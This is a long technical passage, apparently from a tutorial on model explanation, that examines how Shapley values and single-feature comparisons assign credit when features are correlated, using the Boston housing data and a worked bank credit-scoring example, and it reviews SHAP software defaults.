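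Mase and colleagues found what looks like an extrapolation error in the Boston data. They trained a model made of many decision trees to predict an area's median house price from 13 features, and explained its prediction for the 205th area. They picked this area because some of its hybrids lie far from any real area, but they report that many other areas would have worked as well.

The model predicts a price of 28.38 (in thousands of dollars) for this area and 13.43 for a baseline with the average value of every feature. It predicts 14.17 for a hybrid that combines the area's large lots with the average crime rate. If the hybrid also keeps the area's other values, a single-feature comparison would attribute 14.21 of the 14.95 difference to the low crime rate. No area in the data has that combination of crime rate and lot sizes.

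Mase and colleagues computed Shapley values for the 205th area in two ways. When they used hybrids of that area and the baseline, crime rate was the most important feature. When they used only real areas, averaging the model's predictions over those similar to the 205th on some of the features, crime rate was among the least important. The number of rooms, the share of large lots and the share of lower-status residents then mattered most.

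They believe crime ranked high in the version with hybrids because of the unreliable prediction of 14.17. This is plausible, but comparing the two versions doesn't isolate that effect, because the version with hybrids addresses the function question and the version with real areas addresses the information question. The share of large lots had no importance with hybrids, since the model hardly uses it. It ranked second with real areas because areas with large lots tend to have few lower-status residents, and the model does use that feature. Some of crime's fall in rank could have a similar cause.

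A cleaner check would keep one method and separate its hybrids into realistic and unrealistic ones. Mase and colleagues did this for the 205th area and found that a substantial part of the hybrid-based Shapley values came from unrealistic hybrids.

They also measured how common such inputs are. They made artificial rows by drawing each feature independently from its own distribution, and called a row realistic if some real row was similar to it on all features. With a distance threshold of 0.2, about 13% of the artificial Boston rows were realistic, compared with over 90% of real rows held out from the reference data. For 1,045 Titanic passengers with six features, 86% of artificial rows and 90% to 96% of held-out rows were realistic.

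The scale of the problem varies widely between datasets. Mase and colleagues attribute the difference partly to Boston having more features and partly to its strongly patterned pairs of features, such as crime rate and lot size. Their test broke the links among all 13 features at once, whereas a single-feature comparison takes 12 of them from the same real area. The 13% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of realistic inputs in a single-feature comparison.

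### Four checks and what they miss

These checks matter most when a model's owner has an interest in how the explanation turns out. Slack and co-authors showed in 2020 that explanations that rely on hybrid inputs can be manipulated. According to *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026), such manipulation can also produce misleading scores on metrics that people use to judge explanations.

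The simplest check is to plot pairs of features, with real rows and hybrids in different colours. Mase and colleagues do this for crime rate against large lots, and for hip size against waist size in a dataset on body fat. In both plots, many hybrids lie well away from the real points. With 13 features there are 78 pairs, but only 12 include the feature that the analyst changed.

Pairwise plots can't show an impossible combination of three features. Suppose a haulage firm requires a permit from anyone who both drives a lorry and handles chemicals. Some drivers have no permit, some chemical handlers have no permit, and some permit holders do both jobs. Each pair of features therefore looks normal, although nobody does both jobs without a permit. Mase and colleagues construct a function that equals 1 for a missing combination like this one and 0 for all others. The function outputs 0 for every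 real employee. But if we explain the output for someone who does both jobs, removing her permit raises it to 1, so the permit gets a credit of −1.

The distance from each hybrid to the nearest real row takes all features into account at once. The analyst puts the features on comparable scales, then measures this distance for the hybrids and for held-out real rows. The held-out rows are needed for comparison because even a real new row will be some distance from the existing ones. If most hybrids are farther from the data than 95% of the held-out rows are, the hybrids are probably unrealistic.

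With many features, distance is a weak test of a change to one of them. If 100 independent features each have a standard deviation of 1, two rows are typically about 14 units apart, and even moving one feature by three standard deviations raises this only to about 14.5. A logically contradictory record, such as one of a pregnant man, may also be very close to a real record, differing in only one field. The regression described earlier is more sensitive to such changes because it compares the changed feature with what the others predict, but a linear regression can only find roughly linear relationships.

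The analyst could instead train a classifier to separate real rows from hybrids. If it does no better than chance on new rows, the hybrids are hard to tell from real rows. In *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) consider hybrids that take one group of features from one program file and the rest from another. They prove that these hybrids have a different distribution from real files whenever the two groups of features are dependent. So with enough data, a sufficiently flexible classifier should be able to detect any such dependence.

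In the bank example with equal numbers of applicants with counts of 0 and 1, the records disagree in half of the hybrid rows made by shuffling one column. The best classifier labels a row hybrid if its records disagree and real otherwise. On equal numbers of real and hybrid rows, it correctly labels all the real rows and half the hybrids, so its accuracy is 75%.

But a difference in distribution doesn't mean that the hybrids are impossible. Mohseni and colleagues' proof doesn't establish their conclusion that no real program would produce the hybrid files. Two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.5 also fail the test, although every combination of their values could occur. The test can also miss hybrids that are impossible. In the earlier case where two features are never both 1 and their correlation is −0.05, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of 50.25% on shuffled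 rows. An analyst would take this for chance, even though one of the hybrids never occurs. It is therefore better to train the classifier on the hybrids that the explanation uses and check its score for each one.

None of these checks uses the model being explained. A hybrid far from the data does no harm if the model extrapolates correctly, as the linear model did in the simulation, but a model can still give an erratic output for a hybrid close to the data. Molnar and colleagues note that dataset-level methods give all these outputs equal weight when averaging, however uncertain each one is.

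The analyst can check the outputs by training the same kind of model several times, with different random starting points or resampled data. Each run keeps every feature, unlike refitting as a remedy, which removes or scrambles one. If the models' outputs match on held-out real rows but differ on the hybrids, the data don't determine the hybrid outputs that the credits depend on. For example, if six runs produced models A to F, their outputs would match for every real applicant but range from −2 to 2 for the hybrid (0, 1).

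This check requires access to the training data and procedure, which someone outside the bank may not have. It can also be falsely reassuring, because models may agree where there are no data. Two large forests may return nearly the same mixture in an empty corner, since each averages over hundreds of trees. If the bank's training procedure fits a linear model and penalises the sum of the squared weights, every run will produce model C, which returns 1 for (0, 1), although no applicant's record supports that value over any other.

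## Checking whether the split of credit is an accident of training

When two features always agree, the training procedure determines how a single-feature comparison divides the credit between them. To check whether a split is an accident, an analyst has to know which parts of the procedure affect it and then vary them.

### Penalties on large weights

When a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained on the bank's two identical counts, its predictions for real applicants depend only on the sum of the weights, s = w₁ + w₂. Analysts often add a penalty on large weights so that the model fits less of the noise in the data, and the choice of penalty affects how s is split between w₁ and w₂.

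Ridge regression adds λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the mean squared error, where λ is the strength of the penalty. Write the weights as w₁ = s/2 + d and w₂ = s/2 − d, so that d measures how unequal they are. Then

w₁² + w₂² = s²/2 + 2d²

The error doesn't depend on d, so the total is smallest at d = 0. Ridge therefore gives both counts the same weight.

The lasso adds λ(|w₁| + |w₂|) instead. For any two weights,

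|w₁| + |w₂| ≥ |w₁ + w₂| = |s|

and the two sides are equal unless the weights have opposite signs. With s = 2, the penalty (leaving out λ) is 2 for weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0.3, 1.7), but 6 for (4, −2). So the lasso rules out opposite signs and leaves all the other splits tied.

The solver then breaks the tie. Coordinate descent, a common solver, updates one weight at a time. Starting with both weights at zero, it raises w₁ until any further increase would add as much to the penalty as it takes off the error. Since x₂ is the same column, raising w₂ wouldn't help either, so w₂ stays at 0. If the analyst swaps the columns, all the weight goes to the other count. The order of the columns in a file can therefore determine which record the bank blames for an applicant's score.

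Ridge doesn't have this problem, but it splits the credit equally only if both counts use the same units. If the agency recorded each missed payment as 2 instead of 1, ridge would give the bank's count a credit of 0.4 and the agency's 1.6 (ignoring a slight shrinkage of the total). The lasso would give all the credit to the agency's count. Putting the columns on the same scale before training avoids this.

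Ridge can also hide a real difference. Suppose the counts differ by one payment for one applicant in 1,000, equally often in each direction, and the true risk depends only on the bank's count, with a weight of 2. The gap between the weights should then be 2, but ridge shrinks it to

2 × 0.001 / (0.001 + 2λ)

With λ = 0.01, the gap is about 0.1, and the two counts look almost equally important. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) recommends penalties such as ridge for linear models with correlated features, because credit may otherwise be split "somewhat arbitrarily". A penalty makes the split repeatable, but not necessarily right about the applicants.

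For some purposes, an even spread is what the analyst wants. In their experiment on gene-expression data, Chen and colleagues compared the lasso with the elastic net, which combines both penalties and so spreads weight over correlated genes. Shapley values with marginal replacement recovered more of the true features from the elastic net than from the lasso. (Conditional replacement can spread the credit in the attribution step instead, even if the model is a lasso.)

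### Split order and random starting weights

In a decision tree, the split of credit depends on which feature the tree checks first and at what threshold. Suppose applicants have missed 0, 1 or 2 payments, the two counts always agree, and the score is twice the count. Here are two trees that give every real applicant the right score:

- Tree 1 checks whether x₁ is at least 1. If not, it returns 0. If so, it checks whether x₂ is at least 2, and returns 4 if it is and 2 if it isn't.
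- Tree 2 checks whether x₁ is at least 2. If so, it returns 4. If not, it checks whether x₂ is at least 1, and returns 2 if it is and 0 if it isn't.

For an applicant with two missed payments and a baseline of (0, 0), Tree 1 gives x₁ a credit of 4 and x₂ a credit of 2. In Tree 2, the credits are 2 and 0. Swapping the features within either tree swaps their credits, again without changing any real applicant's score.

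When two columns are identical, the same split on either one scores equally well. Some programs choose the column that comes first, and others choose at random. If the columns are nearly identical, a few training rows can determine which one the program chooses.

Chance enters neural networks through their starting weights, as the linear model illustrates. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the error with respect to that weight. When two columns are identical, the slopes for their weights are equal, so both weights change by the same amount at every step and the difference between them stays constant. Weights that start at (0.5, −0.3) end at (1.4, 0.6), while weights that start at (3, −3) end at (4, −2). In a neural network's first layer, the weights from two identical inputs to any unit also keep a constant difference.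 The random seed, the number that sets the starting weights, therefore affects the credits for as long as the two columns agree, unless a penalty pulls the weights together.

### Equally accurate models that use different features

Sundararajan and Najmi warn in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) that the credits for two highly correlated features can vary a lot between linear models that are trained without a penalty and predict equally well, as they do for models A to D.

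Sundararajan and Najmi trained two models that had similar accuracy but used different features. The data covered 442 diabetes patients, with ten features each and a measure of how far the disease had progressed a year later. A lasso model explained 35% of the variance in the outcome using body mass index, the fifth of six blood measurements and, with a tiny weight, blood pressure. A random forest with two small trees explained 38% using body mass index and the fifth and sixth blood measurements. Switching off blood pressure therefore can't affect the forest's output, and switching off the sixth blood measurement can't affect the lasso's. Sundararajan and Najmi trained these models to compare attribution methods, and didn't test whether correlation was why the models used different features.

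Mase and colleagues (2020) draw on this work and on *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020). They warn that a model may use two highly correlated features very unequally, perhaps because of a lasso penalty, and that it is then unpredictable which one an attribution will rank as important.

Kumar and colleagues object more broadly that scores based on marginal replacement depend on properties of the model that have nothing to do with what it learned from the data. Their example has two independent features, x₁ and x₂, and a third that an analyst computed from them, x₃ = x₁x₂. Changing x₃ alone breaks this equation and gives an impossible hybrid.

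The split can be arbitrary even when no two features are correlated. Suppose one model of the same features returns x₃ and another returns x₁ times x₂. They agree on all real data, where x₃ always equals x₁ times x₂. Now switch off one feature at a time at the input (2, 3, 6), with a baseline of zero for each feature. For the first model, x₃ gets a credit of 6 and the others get nothing. For the second, x₁ and x₂ get a credit of 6 each and x₃ gets nothing. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0, all three pairs of features have a correlation of exactly 0.

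### Two terms that cancel on real data

A model can also give credit to features that have nothing to do with the outcome. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, simulated 10,000 rows with five features. The outcome depended on x₄ and x₅:

y = x₄ + x₅ + x₄x₅ + noise

The feature x₃ was closely correlated with x₄. The remaining two, x₁ and x₂, were unrelated to the outcome but almost identical to each other, because x₂ was x₁ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.001.

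They trained a linear model, with added terms for every pair of features, on 70% of the rows. On the rest it explained 99.7% of the variance. But the model contained the expression

0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂

On real rows, the two terms cancel almost exactly. After x₁ is shuffled they no longer cancel, and the output changes by 0.36 times the difference between two unrelated values of x₁. That difference has a variance of 2, so shuffling adds about 0.36² × 2 = 0.26 to the mean squared error, which was 0.01 before. Permutation importance therefore rated both x₁ and x₂ as relevant. Although x₃ carries information about the outcome, it was not rated as relevant, presumably because the model used x₄ instead.

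The value 0.36 is itself an accident of the sample. If the model used ordinary least squares, which has no penalty, the standard error of each of these weights is roughly

0.1 / (√7,000 × 0.001) ≈ 1.2

where 0.1 is the standard deviation of the noise in the outcome and 7,000 is the number of training rows. So weights of 1.5 and −1.5, or −1 and 1, would have been unsurprising. Averaged over many samples, the importance of x₁ would be about 2 × 1.2² ≈ 2.9. For comparison, x₅, on which the outcome really does depend, has an importance of about 4. The run that Ewald and colleagues report was a mild case.

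Refitting with a different random seed wouldn't have revealed this, since least squares always gives the same answer on the same rows. The analyst would have to draw new rows or add a penalty. Ridge or the lasso would shrink the pair of weights towards zero, because the weights add to the penalty and barely improve the fit. Shuffling x₁ and x₂ together, so that their values still match, would also give the pair an importance close to zero.

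Ewald and colleagues use an even simpler example to prove that a feature can have non-zero permutation importance without being associated with the outcome. In it, x₂ equals x₁, the outcome is unrelated to both, and the model is x₁ − x₂, so the model returns 0 on every real row. If x₁ and the outcome each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the model's mean squared error is 1. Shuffling x₁ raises the error to 3, so a feature that never affects a real prediction has an importance of 2.

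### How much attributions vary between trained networks

Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, measured this kind of variation on artificial maps of sea-surface temperature with the same pattern of correlations as real ones. Each map had 460 ocean cells, and each cell was a feature. They calculated the outcome as a sum of 460 functions, one for each cell, so they knew the correct credit for every cell.

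They then strengthened the correlations in nine steps. By their formula, two cells with no correlation in the real data have a correlation of 0.10 at the first level, 0.85 at the fifth, 0.94 at the sixth and 0.9996 at the ninth. At each level, they made datasets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 maps and trained ten networks on each, for a total of 360 networks. The ten networks trained on each dataset differed only in their random starting weights.

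Krell and colleagues explained the predictions with two main methods, SHAP and Input × Gradient, which multiplies each cell's value by the slope of the output with respect to that cell. They measured how closely each network's map of credits correlated with the correct map and with the maps from the other nine networks.

Average agreement didn't fall as the cells became more correlated, although they had expected it to. With 1,000 training maps, it rose at first. But the spread grew considerably, and rose sharply at the sixth level. Many attributions were closer to the truth than before, but more were badly wrong. With 1,000,000 training maps, nearly all the attributions were close to correct at every level of correlation.

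The spread could arise because the networks learned different functions or because the attribution methods described the networks less well. To test this, Krell and colleagues replaced cells with other values and checked whether the output changed in line with the credits. The match didn't get worse as the correlations grew, so they concluded that the networks had learned different functions. This fits the algebra for identical columns. However, networks trained on only 1,000 maps were less accurate, and Krell and colleagues kept all of them in the comparison, so some of the disagreement there may come from poor fits rather than from equally good alternatives.

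Much of the disagreement was over how to split credit between neighbouring cells. When Krell and colleagues scored blocks of 2 × 2 cells instead of single cells, agreement with the correct credits rose substantially, often most where the correlations were strongest. Running SHAP on the blocks gave nearly the same results as adding up the credits of the single cells. We would expect this from networks that have learned an additive function, but in an earlier study of a fog-prediction network by some of the same researchers, the results changed greatly with block size.

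### Measuring the range

An analyst with the training data can apply the same idea to a single prediction:

1. Decide how much worse than the deployed model another model may be and still count as equally good. The decision has to come before anyone looks at the credits. A reasonable limit is one standard error of the difference in loss on the same held-out rows.
2. Train many more models. Change the random seed, the order of the columns, the sample of rows, and the type and strength of the penalty. Changing only the seed isn't enough, since ridge and least squares don't depend on it.
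3. Discard the models that exceed the limit.
4. Check that the remaining models give the applicant in question roughly the same score. Two models can be equally accurate on average and still disagree about her, and their credits would then explain different numbers.
5. With the same baseline for every model, compute the credit for each feature, and the credit for switching off the correlated features together.
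6. Report the deployed model's credits along with the lowest and highest values among the models that remain.

If the runs produced the six models of the bank example, the bank's count would range from 0 to 4, the agency's would range from −2 to 2, and the pair would stay at exactly 2. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) advises lenders to treat strongly correlated predictors as one joint predictor.

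Attribution methods that use random sampling add variation of their own. Krell and colleagues found that SHAP gave different credits for the same network and the same map when it used 1,000 or 5,000 evaluations, and became stable only at 10,000. It's worth explaining one model several times before concluding that training caused the differences between models.

Krell and colleagues also found that when networks agreed about a map, they tended to agree with the correct credits. They suggest treating disagreement between networks as a warning sign when nobody knows the correct credits, but say this still needs testing on other data and other types of network. Agreement doesn't guarantee that the credits are correct, since ridge models will all agree on an equal split.

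### Model class reliance

Retraining only finds models that the chosen procedures happen to produce. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed a formal version, called model class reliance, that covers every good model of a given kind. It starts from a class of models, such as all linear models, a reference model f₀ and a tolerance ε. The models in the class whose expected loss is at most ε above that of f₀ form what statisticians call a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The reliance of a model f on feature j is

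MRⱼ(f) = (expected loss with feature j shuffled) / (expected loss with feature j intact)

Model class reliance is the range from the smallest to the largest value of MRⱼ(f) in the Rashomon set. If the smallest value is well above 1, every good model in the class depends on the feature. If the largest value is close to 1, none of them depends on it much. A wide range means that equally good models differ in how much they use it.

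For linear models, we can calculate a similar range for the credits themselves. Suppose two features and the outcome each have a standard deviation of 1, and the features have a correlation of r. Changing the best weights by a and b adds a² + b² + 2rab to the mean squared error. If the error may rise by at most ε, the furthest that one weight can move in either direction is

√(ε / (1 − r²))

and the furthest that the sum of the two weights can move is

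√(2ε / (1 + r))

One weight is the credit for a feature that lies one standard deviation above its baseline, and the sum is the credit for both when both do. With ε = 0.01, or 1% of the outcome's variance, the limits are:

| Correlation r | One feature's credit can move by | The pair's credit can move by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.10 | ±0.14 |
| 0.5 | ±0.12 | ±0.12 |
| 0.9 | ±0.23 | ±0.10 |
| 0.99 | ±0.71 | ±0.10 |
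| 0.999 | ±2.24 | ±0.10 |

At a correlation of 0.999, a feature with a credit of 1 in the best model could have a credit of −1 or 3 in another model that is almost as accurate, while the pair's credit barely changes. As r approaches 1, the amount by which a single feature's credit can vary grows without bound. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) reaches the same result for a related measure, and argues that an infinitely wide confidence interval is appropriate because estimating the importance of one among several perfectly correlated variables "should be an impossible inferential task".

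The range also depends on the class of models. If the class contains only linear models without negative weights, the credit for each of the bank's two counts lies between 0 and 2. A bank might have good reason to restrict the class this way, since a missed payment shouldn't lower anyone's risk score.

An analyst who wants to know what the bank's own procedure might have produced should retrain with that procedure, although retraining can miss plausible models. Finding out what can be established from the data requires the wider range given by model class reliance, even though that range can include models nobody would train, such as one with weights of 100 and −98.

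### When only the deployed model matters

One could object that none of these other models was used to refuse the applicant a loan. Mase and colleagues take this position in their 2020 paper, saying that an explanation should use only the deployed model. They are right about the function question, because credits of 2 and 0 correctly describe a model that uses only the bank's count, even if the lasso could as easily have selected the agency's.

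The same is true of the terms that cancelled in the simulation by Ewald and colleagues. If x₁ and x₂ came from two sensors and one started reading one unit too high, the model's output would shift by 0.36. Whoever maintains the model needs to know that, and averaging over better-behaved models would hide it.

The objection fails once someone uses the credits to draw any conclusion about applicants in general. The bank's model may not use the agency's count even though the count predicts default. Krell and colleagues cite Flora and co-authors, who similarly conclude that an explanation which holds for only one of several equally good models can help to debug that model but may mislead people about the real world.

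Even an accurate account of the deployed model may soon be out of date. If the bank retrains every month, an applicant whose records and score haven't changed could be told in March that her own bank's file counted against her, and in April that the agency's did. A lender that wanted one record to look irrelevant could also put the other column first and train a lasso with coordinate descent. The credits would be correct for the deployed model, and a regulator could learn only from the range that an equally accurate model could have relied on the other record.

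## Averaging over every subset of features

A single-feature comparison switches each feature off while all the others stay on, so model E's two counts each get a credit of 0 and model F's each get the full 2. The Shapley value instead switches the features on one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds to the prediction.

### The formula and its four axioms

Lloyd Shapley devised the measure in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members. To apply it to a model, we need a value function v(S), which gives the model's output when we know only the features in the set S. With d features, the credit for feature j is

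φⱼ = Σ { |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! } × { v(S with j added) − v(S) }

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain j, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of the d! possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. The second is what j adds to S.

Mase and colleagues work through the weights for three features, which can be added in six orders. Feature x₁ comes first in two orders, last in two, and second in two, once after x₂ and once after x₃. Its credit is therefore one-third of what it adds to the empty set, plus one-third of what it adds to x₂ and x₃ together, plus one-sixth of what it adds to each of them alone.

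Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the credits sum to the difference between the output with all features known and the output with none known.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Symmetry: if two features add the same amount to every set that contains neither of them, they get equal credit.
- Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, its credits are the sums of theirs.

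Mase and colleagues find the dummy and symmetry axioms compelling, and additivity more debatable. But additivity is convenient in practice. For example, an analyst can compute the credits for each tree in a random forest and average them.

### From regression to single predictions

Statisticians used the idea before it reached machine learning. As Mase and colleagues recount, Lindeman and co-authors proposed a measure in 1980 that is equivalent to a Shapley value in which v(S) is the share of variance that a linear regression on S explains. The measure scores features over a whole dataset and needs a separate regression for every subset of features.

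Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the formula to single predictions in 2010. They kept one fitted model and filled in the missing features with random values. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP ("SHapley Additive exPlanations"), which made the approach popular. Chen and colleagues point out that Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) by conditional replacement but approximated it by marginal replacement.

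The simplest value function uses a single baseline. To compute v(S), we keep the applicant's values for the features in S and take the rest from the baseline. The Shapley values computed from this function are called baseline Shapley values.

### Shapley values for the six models

We can explain the score of the applicant at (1, 1) against the baseline (0, 0). For model E, which doubles the larger count, the four values are

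v(neither) = f(0, 0) = 0  
v(x₁) = f(1, 0) = 2  
v(x₂) = f(0, 1) = 2  
v(both) = f(1, 1) = 2

If x₁ comes first, it adds 2 − 0 = 2, and x₂ then adds 2 − 2 = 0. If x₂ comes first, it adds 2 and x₁ adds 0. Averaged over the two orders, x₁ and x₂ each add 1.

For model D = 4x₁ − 2x₂, the values are

v(neither) = f(0, 0) = 0  
v(x₁) = f(1, 0) = 4  
v(x₂) = f(0, 1) = −2  
v(both) = f(1, 1) = 2

If x₁ comes first, it adds 4 − 0 = 4, and x₂ then adds 2 − 4 = −2. If x₂ comes first, it adds −2 − 0 = −2, and x₁ then adds 2 − (−2) = 4. The order makes no difference because the model is additive, so x₁ gets a credit of 4 and x₂ gets −2.

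The table lists the credits for all six models, with x₁ before x₂ in each cell.

| Model | Added when x₁ comes first | Added when x₂ comes first | Shapley values | Single-feature credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 2x₁ | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| B = 2x₂ | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| C = x₁ + x₂ | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| D = 4x₁ − 2x₂ | 4, −2 | 4, −2 | 4, −2 | 4, −2 |
| E = 2max(x₁, x₂) | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
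| F = 2min(x₁, x₂) | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

### What the averaging repairs

The Shapley values sum to 2 for every model, and E's redundant counts no longer both get zero. Shapley values also fix the measles example, where switching off one feature at a time gave credits of 0.90 and 0.87 for a difference of 0.90. Exposure adds 0.03 if it comes first and 0.90 if it comes second, for an average of 0.465. Lack of immunity adds 0 if it comes first and 0.87 if it comes second, for an average of 0.435, which brings the total to 0.90.

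Shapley values also don't depend on the direction of the comparison. If we explain an applicant at (0, 0) against a baseline of (1, 1), each count gets −1 under both E and F. Single-feature comparisons gave −2 each under E and 0 each under F.

But the applicant can no longer use a Shapley value to predict what will happen if she changes something. Each count has a credit of 1 under C, E and F, yet correcting only the bank's record would lower her score by 1 under C, by nothing under E and by 2 under F.

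An analyst can recover some of this by reporting interactions separately. For tree models, SHAP can return a table with each feature's main effect on the diagonal and the interactions between pairs elsewhere, so that each row sums to that feature's Shapley value. With our baseline, each count would have a main effect of 2 and an interaction of −1 under E, and a main effect of 0 and an interaction of 1 under F. But we can't determine from the data which of these tables is right.

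### What it leaves arbitrary

Models A, B and D keep exactly the credits they had before. The formula that covers all six models,

f(x₁, x₂) = (1 + k)x₁ + (1 − k)x₂ + m|x₁ − x₂|

shows how far the repair goes. The single-feature credits were 1 + k − m and 1 − k − m. The Shapley values are

φ₁ = ½{ f(1, 0) − f(0, 0) } + ½{ f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) } = 1 + k  
φ₂ = ½{ f(0, 1) − f(0, 0) } + ½{ f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) } = 1 − k

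Averaging over the two orders removes m but leaves k, which the data don't determine either. For the model with k = 75 and m = −24, the single-feature credits were 100 and −50, and the Shapley values are 76 and −74.

The symmetry axiom doesn't rule this out, even though the two counts are identical in the data. It requires equal credit for features that play the same role in the function, not for features that merely carry the same information. In model A, x₁ adds 2 to the empty set and x₂ adds 0, so the axiom doesn't require them to get equal credit.

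The other axioms force the lopsided credits. In model A, x₂ adds nothing to any set, so the dummy axiom gives it zero, and efficiency then gives the whole 2 to x₁. Model D is the sum of two functions, 4x₁ and −2x₂. The dummy and efficiency axioms give x₁ a credit of 4 for the first function and x₂ a credit of −2 for the second, and additivity combines them. Anyone who accepts the axioms and this value function must also accept that the agency's record of a missed payment lowered the applicant's risk score by 2.

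Mase and colleagues argue that the axioms have considerable force only if the value function is reasonable. In the bank example, baseline Shapley values depend on v(x₁) = f(1, 0) and v(x₂) = f(0, 1), two outputs that can't be checked against any applicant's record. With conditional replacement, either count would reveal the other, so symmetry would apply to all six models.

### How many hybrids the formula needs

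With d features there are 2^d subsets, and the formula uses the model's output on one input for each subset. Only the applicant (all features on) and the baseline (all features off) are certain to be real cases, and the baseline only if it is itself a real case. If the applicant differs from the baseline on every feature, the other 2^d − 2 inputs are hybrids that mix values from both.

| Number of features | Hybrids in single-feature comparisons | Hybrids in Shapley values | All inputs for Shapley values |
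|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,022 | 1,024 |
| 13 (as in the Boston data) | 13 | 8,190 | 8,192 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,574 | 1,048,576 |

Most of the weight in the average also goes to comparisons between two hybrids. A feature is equally likely to take any position in the order. With ten features, it comes last in a tenth of the orders, where it adds its single-feature credit. In another tenth it comes first, and we compare the baseline with a hybrid. In the remaining eight-tenths, we subtract the output for one hybrid from the output for another.

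Suppose the bank's table has the two counts and eight other features that are independent of them and of each other. A hybrid that takes both counts from the same person is then realistic. But exactly one count is switched on in 512 of the 1,024 inputs, so half the inputs describe an applicant whose records disagree, compared with only two of the ten hybrids in single-feature comparisons. We can't avoid the problem by choosing the orders carefully, because one count always has to be switched on before the other.

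The number of sets also limits exact calculation. SHAP recommends its exact method for fewer than about 15 features that differ from the background data. With more features, analysts often average over randomly drawn orders instead. This saves time, but a single order of ten features still runs through 11 inputs, nine of which are hybrids.

Averaging over too few feature orders makes the result depend on the order again. SHAP's tree explainer has had a fast approximation that uses only one order, and its documentation warns that this puts too much weight on the lower splits of a tree.

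### Marginal replacement as an average over baselines

A single baseline is hard to justify when applicants vary widely. Marginal replacement uses many, usually rows from a dataset. For each set S, we keep the applicant's values for the features in S, take the others from each row in turn, and average the outputs:

v(S) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(applicant's values for S, row i's values for the rest)

This value function is the average of n baseline value functions. The Shapley formula is a sum of values of v with fixed weights, so the credits are also the average of n sets of baseline Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey describe the single baseline as the limiting case in which every replacement comes from one fixed point.

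For the bank, take an applicant with t missed payments and a background of real applicants who average t̄. Working through the formula as before gives

φ₁ = (1 + k)(t − t̄)  
φ₂ = (1 − k)(t − t̄)

If half the background applicants have missed no payments and half have missed one, then t̄ = 0.5, and the credits for our applicant are 1 and 0 under A, 0 and 1 under B, 2 and −1 under D, and 0.5 each under C, E and F. In each case, the two credits sum to 1, the difference between her score of 2 and the average score of 1. The choice of background applicants affects this total, but the proportion each feature receives depends only on k, however many real applicants we average over.

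The number of hybrids grows again. With ten features and 100 background rows, there can be 102,200 hybrids alongside 101 real inputs.

The result also depends on whether the missing values come from the same row. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's version, as Mase and colleagues describe it, draws each missing feature independently, so even the output with no features known is an average over hybrids. With the same half-and-half mix of applicants, that average is 1.5 under E and 0.5 under F, although real applicants average 1 under both. Each count therefore gets 0.25 under E and 0.75 under F, because including impossible applicants changes the total to explain.

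Gnasso (2026) argues in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* that marginal replacement inflates the apparent importance of correlated features, the same objection Hooker and Mentch made to permutation importance. Efficiency limits this for the credits of a single prediction, because any excess for one feature must be subtracted from the others. But inflation is still possible, as in model D, where an analyst who ranks features by the absolute size of their credits would miss that the 4 and −2 largely cancel.

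### What SHAP software does by default

SHAP is also a widely used Python package, which uses marginal replacement by default. In its main interface, the analyst can supply a table of background data, and the software draws values for the missing features from it.

By default, SHAP uses at most 100 background rows and subsamples any longer table, which can add noticeable noise. If half of a large set of applicants have missed one payment and the rest none, the average count t̄ in a random sample of 100 has a standard error of 0.05. Under model A, the credit for the bank's count is 2(1 − t̄), so the estimate of a credit whose true value is 1 has a standard error of 0.1. Version 0.52.0, from May 2026, added a log message that reports subsampling, according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026).

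For tree models, the default depends on whether the analyst supplies background data:

- With background data, SHAP uses marginal replacement, which it calls "interventional". *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) describes the same default in an earlier version.
- Without background data, SHAP uses a "tree-path-dependent" method. At a split on a missing feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the number of training rows that went down each.

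Gnasso's statement that recent releases default to marginal replacement is therefore right only when analysts supply a background dataset. The path-dependent method also divides credit arbitrarily. If a tree uses only the bank's count, as in model A, the agency's count still gets zero credit.

Defaults also differ between packages. For trees, shapiq defaults to the path-dependent method, so two analysts using different packages with default settings can get different "Shapley values" for the same prediction.

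The units can also cause confusion. For a classifier built with XGBoost, a library for tree models, SHAP by default explains the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the outcome occurs to the probability that it doesn't. The credits add up to the difference between the prediction's log-odds and the background average. An applicant who reads a credit of 0.5 as 50 percentage points of risk will greatly overestimate the feature's effect.

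## Filling in missing features with realistic values

Marginal replacement creates hybrids because it draws the missing values without regard to the known ones. The obvious repair is to draw only values that go with what we know. If the bank's count is 1, we fill in the agency's count from applicants whose bank count is also 1. This is conditional replacement, and its value function is

v(S) = E[f(X) given X_S = x_S]

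where x_S stands for the applicant's values for the features in S. So v(S) is the average output over everyone who shares those values with her. With no features known, it is the overall average, and with all of them known, it is her own score. The Shapley formula stays the same.

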